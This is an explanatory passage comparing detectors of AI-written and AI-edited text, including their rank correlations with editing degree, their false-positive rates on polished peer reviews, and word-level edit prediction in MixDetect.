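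A detector trained on two classes can sometimes order edited texts almost as well. *SnapJudge* measured the rank correlation between detectors' scores and this degree of editing on four datasets. A value of 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relation.

| Detector | Training target | Correlation with editing degree |
|---|---|---|
| EditLens (Llama version) | Editing degree | 0.651 |
| SnapJudge | Human or AI | 0.649 |
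| SnapJudge's text-only counterpart | Human or AI | 0.624 |
| EditLens (RoBERTa version) | Editing degree | 0.561 |
| Binoculars | None | 0.420 |

A rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when almost every score is close to 0 or 1. The order is also too inaccurate to separate polished texts from generated ones. At a threshold that flags only 0.005% of human texts, the two-class detectors flagged between 17% and 42% of peer reviews that people wrote and a language model polished. A stricter threshold would have missed many fully generated reviews.

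One reason may be that editing leaves different traces from generation. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared 273,420 edited texts with human and generated ones. Generated text had a more varied vocabulary and a more even spread of word frequencies than human text. Edited text had only a slightly more varied vocabulary than the originals, and its word frequencies were less evenly spread. A detector that relies on such features therefore need not score edited text halfway between the two classes. This may also help explain why the output of the detectors that Saha and Feizi tested hardly changed with the amount of polishing.

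A single degree can also hide what kind of editing took place. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MIXDETECT*, trained a detector to predict whether a language model changed each word and by how much. Light changes to 40% of the words, with an intensity of 0.25, give the same total of 0.1 as a complete rewrite of 10%. A teacher might accept the light changes but not the rewritten passage, and the word-level predictions can distinguish the two. On texts from Saha and Feizi's collection, MixDetect's total correlated at 0.578 with the degree of polishing requested in the prompt, compared with 0.470 for EditLens. A perfect correlation isn't expected, because language models don't always edit as much or as little as the prompt asks.

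A degree still doesn't measure doubt, so a detector that predicts one needs a second number to show when it is guessing.
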